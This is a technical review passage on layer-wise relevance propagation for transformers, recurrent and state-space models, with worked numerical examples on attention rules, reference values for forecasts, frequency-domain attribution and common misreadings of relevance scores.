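A transformer has no memory that it updates step by step. Its attention layers let each position read directly from other positions. Position j sends out a query, every position i that it can read offers a key, and the match between the two gives a score. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights p(ij) that add up to 1, and the output is a weighted sum:

y(j) = Σᵢ p(ij)·x(i)

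Each term multiplies a gate (the attention weight) by a signal (the content at position i). Real models first multiply the content by a learned matrix to produce vectors called values. Ali and colleagues show that Gradient × Input leaves a surplus here equal to twice the covariance between the scores and the content, multiplied by the output's gradient. The surplus is zero only if the scores and the content are uncorrelated, which is unlikely because the model computes the scores from the content.

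For example, an attention layer reads two tokens with contents 0 and 2. The query is 0.55. Each score is the query times the content, so the scores are 0 and 1.1. The softmax turns them into weights of 0.25 and 0.75, and the output is 0.75·2 = 1.5.

| Method | Token with content 2 | Query | Absorbed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Attention weights detached | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
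| AttnLRP | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Detaching the attention weights, as Ali and colleagues do, turns attention into a linear layer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is the signal-take-all rule from LSTMs. It has the same weakness here, because if one word determines which position the model attends to and another supplies the value at that position, the second word receives all the relevance.

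AttnLRP, which Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, introduced, sends relevance to the queries and keys as well. It works in three steps:

1. Split the relevance of each product of weight and content equally between the two.
2. Pass the weights' relevance back through the softmax. If sᵢ is the weight of token i and Rᵢ its relevance, the score qᵢ receives qᵢ·(Rᵢ − sᵢ·Σⱼ Rⱼ).
3. Split each score's relevance equally between query and key.

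In the example, the content and the attention weight each get 0.75 of relevance. The softmax step absorbs 0.5 of the weight's relevance and passes on only 0.2, which the query and the key split equally.

Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss. When all N scores are zero, the softmax still gives each token a weight of 1/N, so part of its output does not come from the scores. They compare this part to a bias and regard its relevance as preserved in the bias rather than lost. They also report that most strict alternatives, which force the whole amount back onto the scores, can be numerically unstable. The argument is sound but incomplete. It matches the case against spreading an LSTM's biases over its inputs, but the absorbed amount can be large. In an ablation on image models, Nishankar and colleagues found that 29% of the relevance remained when they used the softmax rule and 82% when they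 treated the attention weights as constant.

The evidence on which treatment gives better explanations is mixed. Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than the method of Ali and colleagues on large language models. On ViT-B, a standard image transformer, AttnLRP's most relevant pixel lay on the object in 78% of photographs, against 70% for HiLRP, which holds the weights constant. On DeiT-B, a similar model, AttnLRP scored 84% and HiLRP 90%. In *Playing the Network Backward*, constant weights gave a localisation score of 0.711, compared with 0.624 for ordinary gradients through attention, but that comparison did not include the AttnLRP rule. Constant weights are suited to showing which content produced the output under a given attention pattern, but only a rule that reaches the queries and keys can also credit the words that directed the attention.

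Equal splitting has a further problem when more than two factors multiply. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) proves that AttnLRP's product rules can give different explanations for two programs that compute the same function. Linear attention, a cheaper variant without a softmax, shows how. Its output is a product of query, key and value, and a programmer can multiply them in either order:

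| Order of multiplication | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (query × key) × value | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| query × (key × value) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Both rows conserve relevance, and both programs return the same output. But the query's relevance doubles because of a choice usually made only for computing speed.

Attention also needs information about word order, which transformers represent with positional encodings, numbers that mark each position. *Revisiting LRP* argues that earlier LRP methods for transformers ignore these encodings and so violate conservation. When a model adds the encoding to the word's vector, as in the conservation check by Ali and colleagues, the sum of relevance is correct only if it includes what both the vector and the encoding receive. Each word's score then combines the relevance of its meaning and its position.

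### One explanation for every generated word

When a model generates text, "over time" can refer to the positions of the input tokens, as in an LSTM, or to the steps at which the model generates new tokens. The model makes a new prediction at each step, and each prediction has its own score to divide, so a generated sentence of 23 tokens needs 23 explanations. The token generated at step 5 is part of the output at that step and the input from step 6 onwards.

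A time cut still works for a single prediction if each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. The relevance crossing the cut is the sum of the relevance passed along every attention connection from a position after the cut to one before it, across all layers. Because relevance need not pass through each intermediate step, a distant word's relevance need not shrink as it would through a series of forget gates.

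Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, used conservation to compare two kinds of context. A translation model reads the source sentence and the prefix, which is the part of the translation already written. At every step t, they divided the score of the most likely next token and scaled the total to 1:

R(source) + R(prefix) = 1

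At the first step there is no prefix, so the source's share of the relevance is 1. The source enters the model through the encoder and the prefix through the decoder. At each decoder layer some relevance moves to the encoder, so the decoder's total falls from layer to layer, but the sum over the encoder and decoder should stay the same.

Voita and colleagues trained a transformer on one million English–French sentence pairs and averaged the relevance shares over 1,000 test pairs of equal length. The source's share fell steadily as the translation progressed and dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence token. They consider this natural because, as the prefix grows, it becomes clearer which source words to use and more important to keep the sentence fluent.

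Replacing the prefix with the beginning of an unrelated sentence lowered the source's share of relevance at every position, even when the false prefix was only one token long. This matches a known fault in which a translation model ignores the source and produces fluent but unrelated text. Models trained on more data relied more on the source.

The absolute shares are less reliable than the differences between conditions. Arras, Puri and colleagues state that this version of LRP does not conserve relevance inside the attention layers, and Achtibat and colleagues make the same criticism. If relevance is lost or added there, rescaling the total to 1 can't restore the balance between source and prefix, because the two take different paths through the network. Voita and colleagues also counted only positive contributions, after finding that including negative ones produced patterns they considered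 unreasonable. Such rules can produce explanations that hardly depend on the chosen output, although here the shares clearly changed when the prefix changed.

Even with perfect conservation, the prefix's share of relevance can include information that came from the source. If the model has just written "chat" because the source contains "cat", "chat" is part of the prefix at the next step. Any relevance it receives stops there instead of being traced back to "cat". The source's share can therefore fall even when the translation depends on the source throughout.

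### Rules for operations instead of architectures

Two recent projects try to avoid deriving new rules for each architecture, which takes time. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) presents DynamicLRP, which assigns rules to basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Software for training neural networks already records these operations to compute gradients, and DynamicLRP follows the same record backwards.

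The record lacks some of the numbers that LRP needs. The derivative of a + b with respect to each term is 1, so the software does not store a and b, but LRP cannot divide the sum's relevance without them. DynamicLRP postpones the division and continues backwards until it finds stored values from which it can recompute a and b, then completes the division. Lee and Millan Arias call the placeholder for the postponed division a promise.

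With rules for 47 operations, DynamicLRP covered 31,440 of the 31,465 recorded operations in 15 models. For Mamba-130M, it covered 3,397 of 3,421. The other 24 were all the same array-splitting operation, and a rule for it would be easy to add. The researchers tested faithfulness on two language models and two image models. In question answering, the most relevant token was within the model's chosen answer in 97% of cases for RoBERTa and 99% for Flan-T5, both transformers.

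They did not run a faithfulness test on Mamba, and coverage is a much weaker result. It shows that relevance can get from the output to the input, but the rules might still divide it badly. To illustrate the missing numbers, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing a sum's relevance by the absolute sizes of its terms. In the memory cell that stores 0.8, −0.2 and 0.6 with a forget gate of 0.5, this would give:

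| Rule for addition | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the terms | 0.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| In proportion to absolute sizes | 0.13 | 0.07 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

As in Bach and colleagues' example, a contribution that lowered the output appears to have raised it. Mamba builds its state through a long series of such additions, so a rule like this could misstate the contributions of many steps while conserving the total exactly.

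HiLRP groups operations into four types: linear maps, products of two computed quantities, normalisation or gating, and rearrangements that move numbers without combining them. Each type has one rule that conserves relevance, so a new architecture made only of these types needs no new proof. Nishankar and colleagues applied these rules to many forms of attention in image models. They excluded Mamba's recurrence, which they say requires a fifth rule. MambaLRP seems to provide one, since detaching A, B and C leaves a linear map from the inputs and the old state to the new state.

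The same approach should extend to other recurrent models with computed gates. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues say that their rules apply to any architecture with similar components. xLSTM, a successor to the LSTM, and recent versions of RWKV, a recurrent language model, both multiply an old memory by a computed decay factor and add new content. By analogy with Mamba, detaching the decay factor and the input gate would conserve relevance in this update. But both models can also store products of keys and values and read them out with a query, as linear attention does. If relevance were split equally at each product, the result would depend on the order of multiplication, while detaching the query and key would give all the relevance to the value. Conservation does not require either choice, so a rule for these models would need the same tests against known answers that distinguished between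 the product rules for LSTMs.

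## How should relevance over time be read in forecasts and other applications?

Conservation holds for whatever quantity the backward pass starts from, so what a relevance value means depends on that quantity. A relevance of 3 can mean three degrees of a temperature forecast or a contribution of 3 to a class score, which has no natural unit.

### Class scores and probabilities

Suppose a two-class classifier gives scores of 5 and 3. The softmax turns the difference of 2 into a probability of 0.88 for the first class. Scores of 12 and 10 would give the same probability, but LRP would then have 12 units of relevance to distribute instead of 5.

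LRP usually explains each class score separately, as Arras and colleagues did for text documents. An input that supports several classes can then receive high relevance without helping to choose between them, a problem raised for image networks in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019). Two words could produce the scores of 5 and 3 like this:

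| Explained quantity | Word A | Word B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of class 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Score of class 2 | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| Difference | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Word A has most of the relevance for class 1, but only word B favours class 1 over class 2.

Explaining the probability directly makes gradient-based relevances shrink towards zero as the network becomes more certain. *Deep Relevance Regularization* (2019) shows that, with two classes, the gradient of a probability p is the gradient of the score difference multiplied by p·(1 − p). This factor is about 0.1 at a probability of 0.88 and 0.0001 at 0.9999. The gradient of the score difference doesn't include this factor, so the score difference is the better choice for explaining why a network scored one class above another.

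### Choosing a reference value for a forecast

The relevances of a forecast have the same unit as the forecast. In *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) recommend conserving methods for this reason. They also argue that the user should specify a reference value to compare the prediction with, because zero is often not a useful one.

For example, a model forecasts tomorrow's temperature as 0.5 times today's, plus 0.3 times yesterday's, plus 0.2 times the day before yesterday's. It predicts 20 °C, and the seasonal average is 18 °C.

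| | Two days ago | Yesterday | Today | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 16.5 | 19 | 22 | |
| Share of the 20 °C | 3.3 | 5.7 | 11 | 20 |
| Share of the 2-degree departure from 18 °C | −0.3 | 0.3 | 2 | 2 |

The temperature two days ago contributed 3.3 degrees to the forecast of 20 °C, but it was 1.5 degrees below average, so it lowered the forecast relative to 18 °C. Each day's share of the full forecast also depends on the temperature scale. Today's share is 55% in Celsius but 53% in Fahrenheit, where the forecast is 68 degrees. Today's share of the forecast's departure from 18 °C is 100% on both scales.

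Two simple ways of switching from one question to the other fail. Multiplying the first set of relevances by 2/20 gives 0.33, 0.57 and 1.1, which add up to 2 but don't show the change of sign. Subtracting 18 from the output through its bias leaves the inputs' relevances at 3.3, 5.7 and 11 under the epsilon rule, and gives the bias a relevance of −18. Letzgus and colleagues point out that in larger networks, too, this subtraction leaves the explanation essentially the same apart from an unexplained term.

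In this linear model, subtracting 18 from every input solves the problem. For nonlinear networks, Letzgus and colleagues propose two methods:

- Retraining: a new network learns to predict the departure itself. Its final bias stays fixed so that it can't simply absorb the reference value.
- Restructuring: the last two layers are rewritten to output the departure exactly. The method caps how much of each neuron's activation counts towards the explanation, which mainly reduces the largest activations.

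One example of restructuring uses an auction in which two people bid 1,100 and 900. A small network adds the average bid (1,000) to half the difference between the bids (100), which gives a selling price of 1,100. The seller wants to explain the 100 above a base price of 1,000. Before restructuring, the neuron for the average accounts for 1,000 of the 1,100. Afterwards it accounts for 50 of the 100, so the difference between the bids makes up a much larger share of the explanation.

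Letzgus and colleagues tested retraining and restructuring on five small datasets, using Shapley values (the averages over feature combinations that SHAP approximates) as the standard. Compared with rescaling the original relevances, restructuring reduced the error by about 22% and retraining reduced it by 17%. The networks were feed-forward, so this is only indirect evidence for recurrent ones. Restructuring also needs a ReLU layer before a linear output, and a standard LSTM has no such layer.

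The right reference value depends on what the user wants to know. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, trained a network to estimate the global mean temperature from a simulated map of one year's temperatures, ignoring natural fluctuations. For 2022 it predicted 15.4 °C, which they explained against four reference maps:

| Reference map | Prediction for it | Total to divide | Regions that stood out |
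|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | About 0 °C | 15.4 | Tropics and subtropics |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

The first row explains why the Earth is warmer than 0 °C, and the second explains the warming since the nineteenth century. Mamalakis and colleagues used Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP, which let the user choose the reference. They note that standard LRP implicitly uses zero as the reference. The meaning of zero depends on how researchers prepare the data. If they subtract each input's mean, zero represents average conditions, and an input near its average receives little relevance.

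For weather forecasts, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* suggests comparing the forecast with the average for that day of the year, another forecast, or another member of an ensemble (a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions).

### A model with an output at every step

A network that makes a prediction at every step has a separate total for each one. The memory cell that stores 0.8, −0.2 and 0.6, with a forget gate of 0.5, outputs 1.6, 0.4 and 1.4 at its three steps. LRP divides these outputs as follows:

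| Explained output | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | 1.6 | | | 1.6 |
| After step 2 | 0.8 | −0.4 | | 0.4 |
| After step 3 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Sum | 2.8 | −0.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 |

The bottom row is a correct explanation of the sum of the three outputs, because the shares in LRP don't depend on how much relevance a neuron distributes. But that explanation is useful only if the sum means something. If the outputs are daily changes in a reservoir's level, 3.4 is the change over three days, but it has no clear meaning if they are scores for different classes.

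Even when it is meaningful to sum relevance across outputs, the sum is biased towards early inputs because they can contribute to more outputs. Step 1 can contribute to three outputs and step 3 to only one, so the sums in the bottom row don't show that step 1 mattered most to the third prediction.

Adding absolute relevances loses more information. The three steps would get 2.8, 0.6 and 1.2, which add up to 4.6 and no longer split the outputs among the steps. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* adds absolute scores across outputs for its maps and warns that this hides the sign of an influence and which output it affects.

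### Business processes and grammar

Weinzierl, Zilker and colleagues (2020) used LRP in *XNAP* to explain predictions of the next activity in a business process. Their bidirectional LSTM read the activities recorded so far in a case and predicted the next one with 84% accuracy on 4,580 cases from a software company's help desk and 75.5% on 24,938 cases from a paint company's order records. They used the signal-take-all rule and showed explanations for two randomly chosen cases from each company, one with five activities and one with eight. From the third activity on, each prediction had its own explanation.

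In the help desk data, "Resolve ticket" had high relevance for the prediction that the case would end. In the order records, "Record Invoice Receipt" had high relevance for the prediction of "Clear Invoice". These explanations are plausible, but Weinzierl and colleagues did not test them against a known answer or by changing the inputs, and they left studying the explanations' usefulness to future work. They also observed that the method works better on shorter cases, but four cases are too few to support this.

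Hao studied many more examples, using an existing set of test sentences based on grammatical templates. An LSTM language model read the beginning of a sentence, such as "The keys on the table", and scored "are" and "is" as the next word. Hao explained the difference between the two scores. Summing the relevance within each word or phrase let Hao compare subjects, other nouns and verbs across sentences.

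| Example | Correct verb form | Subject had the largest absolute relevance |
|---|---|---|
| The senators laugh | 100% | 65% |
| The surgeon in front of the ministers laughs | 84% | 32% |
| The officers that the parents hate laugh | 69% | 16% |
| The farmers smile and swim | 99% | 25% |

Across ten templates, the model tended to be more accurate on those where the subject more often had the largest relevance, with a correlation of 0.65. The last row is an understandable exception, because "smile" already shows that the next verb should be plural.

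Hao also found that the relevance of "the" was often similar in size to that of the noun after it, although "the" has the same form in singular and plural. The two relevances tended to have opposite signs. For a strongly relevant noun, their sum was roughly 0.3 times the size of the noun's own relevance, so the noun's score alone would overstate the effect of the whole phrase.

Grammar determines which noun is the subject, but not which words the model used. Poerner and colleagues had tested LRP by treating the subject as the correct answer, whereas Hao relied on LRP to test the model. If the subject has low relevance, either the model or the explanation could be wrong. The correlation with accuracy suggests that LRP found something the model used, but it does not show whether any individual explanation is correct.

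### Weather models

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* compares explanations with known equations, using Lorenz-63, a simplified model of convection with three variables, x, y and z. The model's state circles around two lobes and switches between them unpredictably. A feed-forward network trained to forecast the state a short time ahead explained 99.99% of the variance.

They used the equations to calculate how the true future state responds to small changes in each variable. They then built a matching reference for each type of explanation. For Gradient × Input and LRP, they multiplied the true derivatives by the current state. For Integrated Gradients and SHAP, they averaged the derivatives along a path from a baseline.

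Attribution sizes correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference built for their own type, except under an LRP rule that passes on only positive contributions. Their correlations with the reference for the other type were 0.19 to 0.33. So two methods can disagree strongly because they measure different things, even if both work as intended.

The explanations matched the equations least well on the lobes, where the network's forecasts were most accurate. The researchers suggest that errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well without learning the right dependence on each variable. The test therefore checks the network and the explanation together, and a mismatch could come from a correct explanation of a network that had learned the wrong dependence. The network also took only one state at a time as input, so the study did not test how LRP passes relevance back through time steps.

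*Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* examines a much larger model, the weather-forecasting transformer Aurora, using the Great Storm of 1987 as a case. The backward pass started from the activations of an internal layer over Europe rather than from a forecast of wind or pressure, so the relevances are shares of those activations and have no physical unit.

The relevance lay mainly on the storm's head and fronts. On an ordinary day in 2020, it lay more on fixed geography such as Scandinavia. Masking the most relevant 1% of points in the North Atlantic region changed the forecast of sea-level pressure over Europe 3.31 times as much as masking random points.

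That is some evidence that the highlighted points matter, but it comes from one storm and an easy comparison. Masking the points with the strongest winds would have been a harder comparison. The researchers also interpret the relevance as showing that Aurora links surface winds to the upper atmosphere, which is plausible, but they had no known answer to check this against.

### Moving relevance from time points to frequencies

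A single time point in a sound recording or an electrocardiogram often means little. In *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) move the relevance from time points to frequencies. They use the Fourier transform to write the signal at each time point as a sum of waves of different frequencies. LRP can then divide the time point's relevance among those frequencies, as it would for any other sum.

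If c(k,n) is the contribution of frequency k to the signal x(n) at time n, the relevance of frequency k is:

R(k) = Σₙ c(k,n) / x(n) · R(n)

The contributions to each time point add up to x(n), so summing R(k) over all frequencies gives the same total as summing R(n) over time. The network needs no retraining, but a stabiliser is needed at time points where x(n) is close to zero.

The signal 3, 1, 3, 1 is the sum of a constant 2 and a wave that alternates between +1 and −1. A network that adds the first and third values and subtracts the second and fourth outputs 4.

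| | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Time 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the time point | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 | 4 |
| Part due to the constant | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Part due to the wave | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Over time, the relevance looks scattered. Divided by frequency, all of it belongs to the wave, which is what the network detects.

Vielhaben and colleagues tested the method against a known answer by training a network to detect four frequencies in artificial signals. The right frequencies received 94% of the positive relevance when there was little noise and 80% when the noise was strong. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients did equally well on this simple task.

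Frequencies alone don't show when something happened. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore also divide a signal into short windows and assign relevance to each frequency in each window. Total relevance is still conserved, but each window's relevance equals that of its own time points only if the windows are rectangular and don't overlap. Short windows also make it harder to tell nearby frequencies apart. With windows a tenth as long as the signal, only 36% of the positive relevance fell on the right frequencies in the low-noise task.

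They also trained a network on spoken digits after adding noise to every recording of a zero. The network learned to use the noise as a shortcut and classified 98% of noisy recordings as zero, whatever the digit. Its relevance over time looked much like that of a normal network, except in the silence before and after the digit. Its relevance by frequency was concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was.

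For a heartbeat classifier, frequency zero (the signal's average level) received the most relevance in 44.3% of test recordings. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the network relied on this level, a shortcut they had not planted, instead of the features that cardiologists use. Shifting whole recordings up or down would show whether the classification depends on the average level.

### Common reading errors

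Relevance measures an input's contribution to a network's score, but it is easily mistaken for a causal effect on the outcome. Weinzierl and colleagues give the example of a loan application that a network predicts the bank will decline, with high relevance for the activity "Add details". They suggest that an analyst can infer from this that important details are missing. But even if removing the activity changed the network's prediction, the bank's decision might stay the same, since "Add details" may simply be common in applications that have other problems.

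Good forecasts from the most relevant inputs don't show that those inputs are causes either. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes a recurrent network that predicted air pollution, in which a small subset of variables and time steps had about 80% of the relevance. A network retrained on only that subset made about equally good forecasts. The subset was therefore sufficient for forecasting, but the true causes could be among the discarded inputs if those were correlated with the subset.

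An input with a relevance of zero may still have had influence, because opposite relevances can cancel when added, as those of a singular and a plural noun could in Hao's study. Summing the absolute relevances instead reveals the cancellation.

Relevance does not show the effect of an input that is zero, because the epsilon rule gives that input no relevance. If the input to a river flow model represents a dry day as zero rainfall, that day receives zero relevance even if the lack of rain is the reason for a low forecast. Comparing the forecast with one for average rainfall would show the effect of the dry day.

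Raw relevances are also hard to compare between predictions with different totals. A relevance of 1 is a fifth of a class score of 5 but a twelfth of a score of 12. Forecasts with the same unit and reference value are easier to compare, because a contribution of two degrees is then twice a contribution of one.

Percentages make class scores easier to compare, but they can mislead when positive and negative relevances nearly cancel. If the total is −0.3 degrees, a region that contributed +0.1 has a share of −33%, which looks like a cooling effect. Dividing by the sum of absolute relevances keeps the correct sign and prevents any share from exceeding 100%, but the shares no longer add up to 100%.
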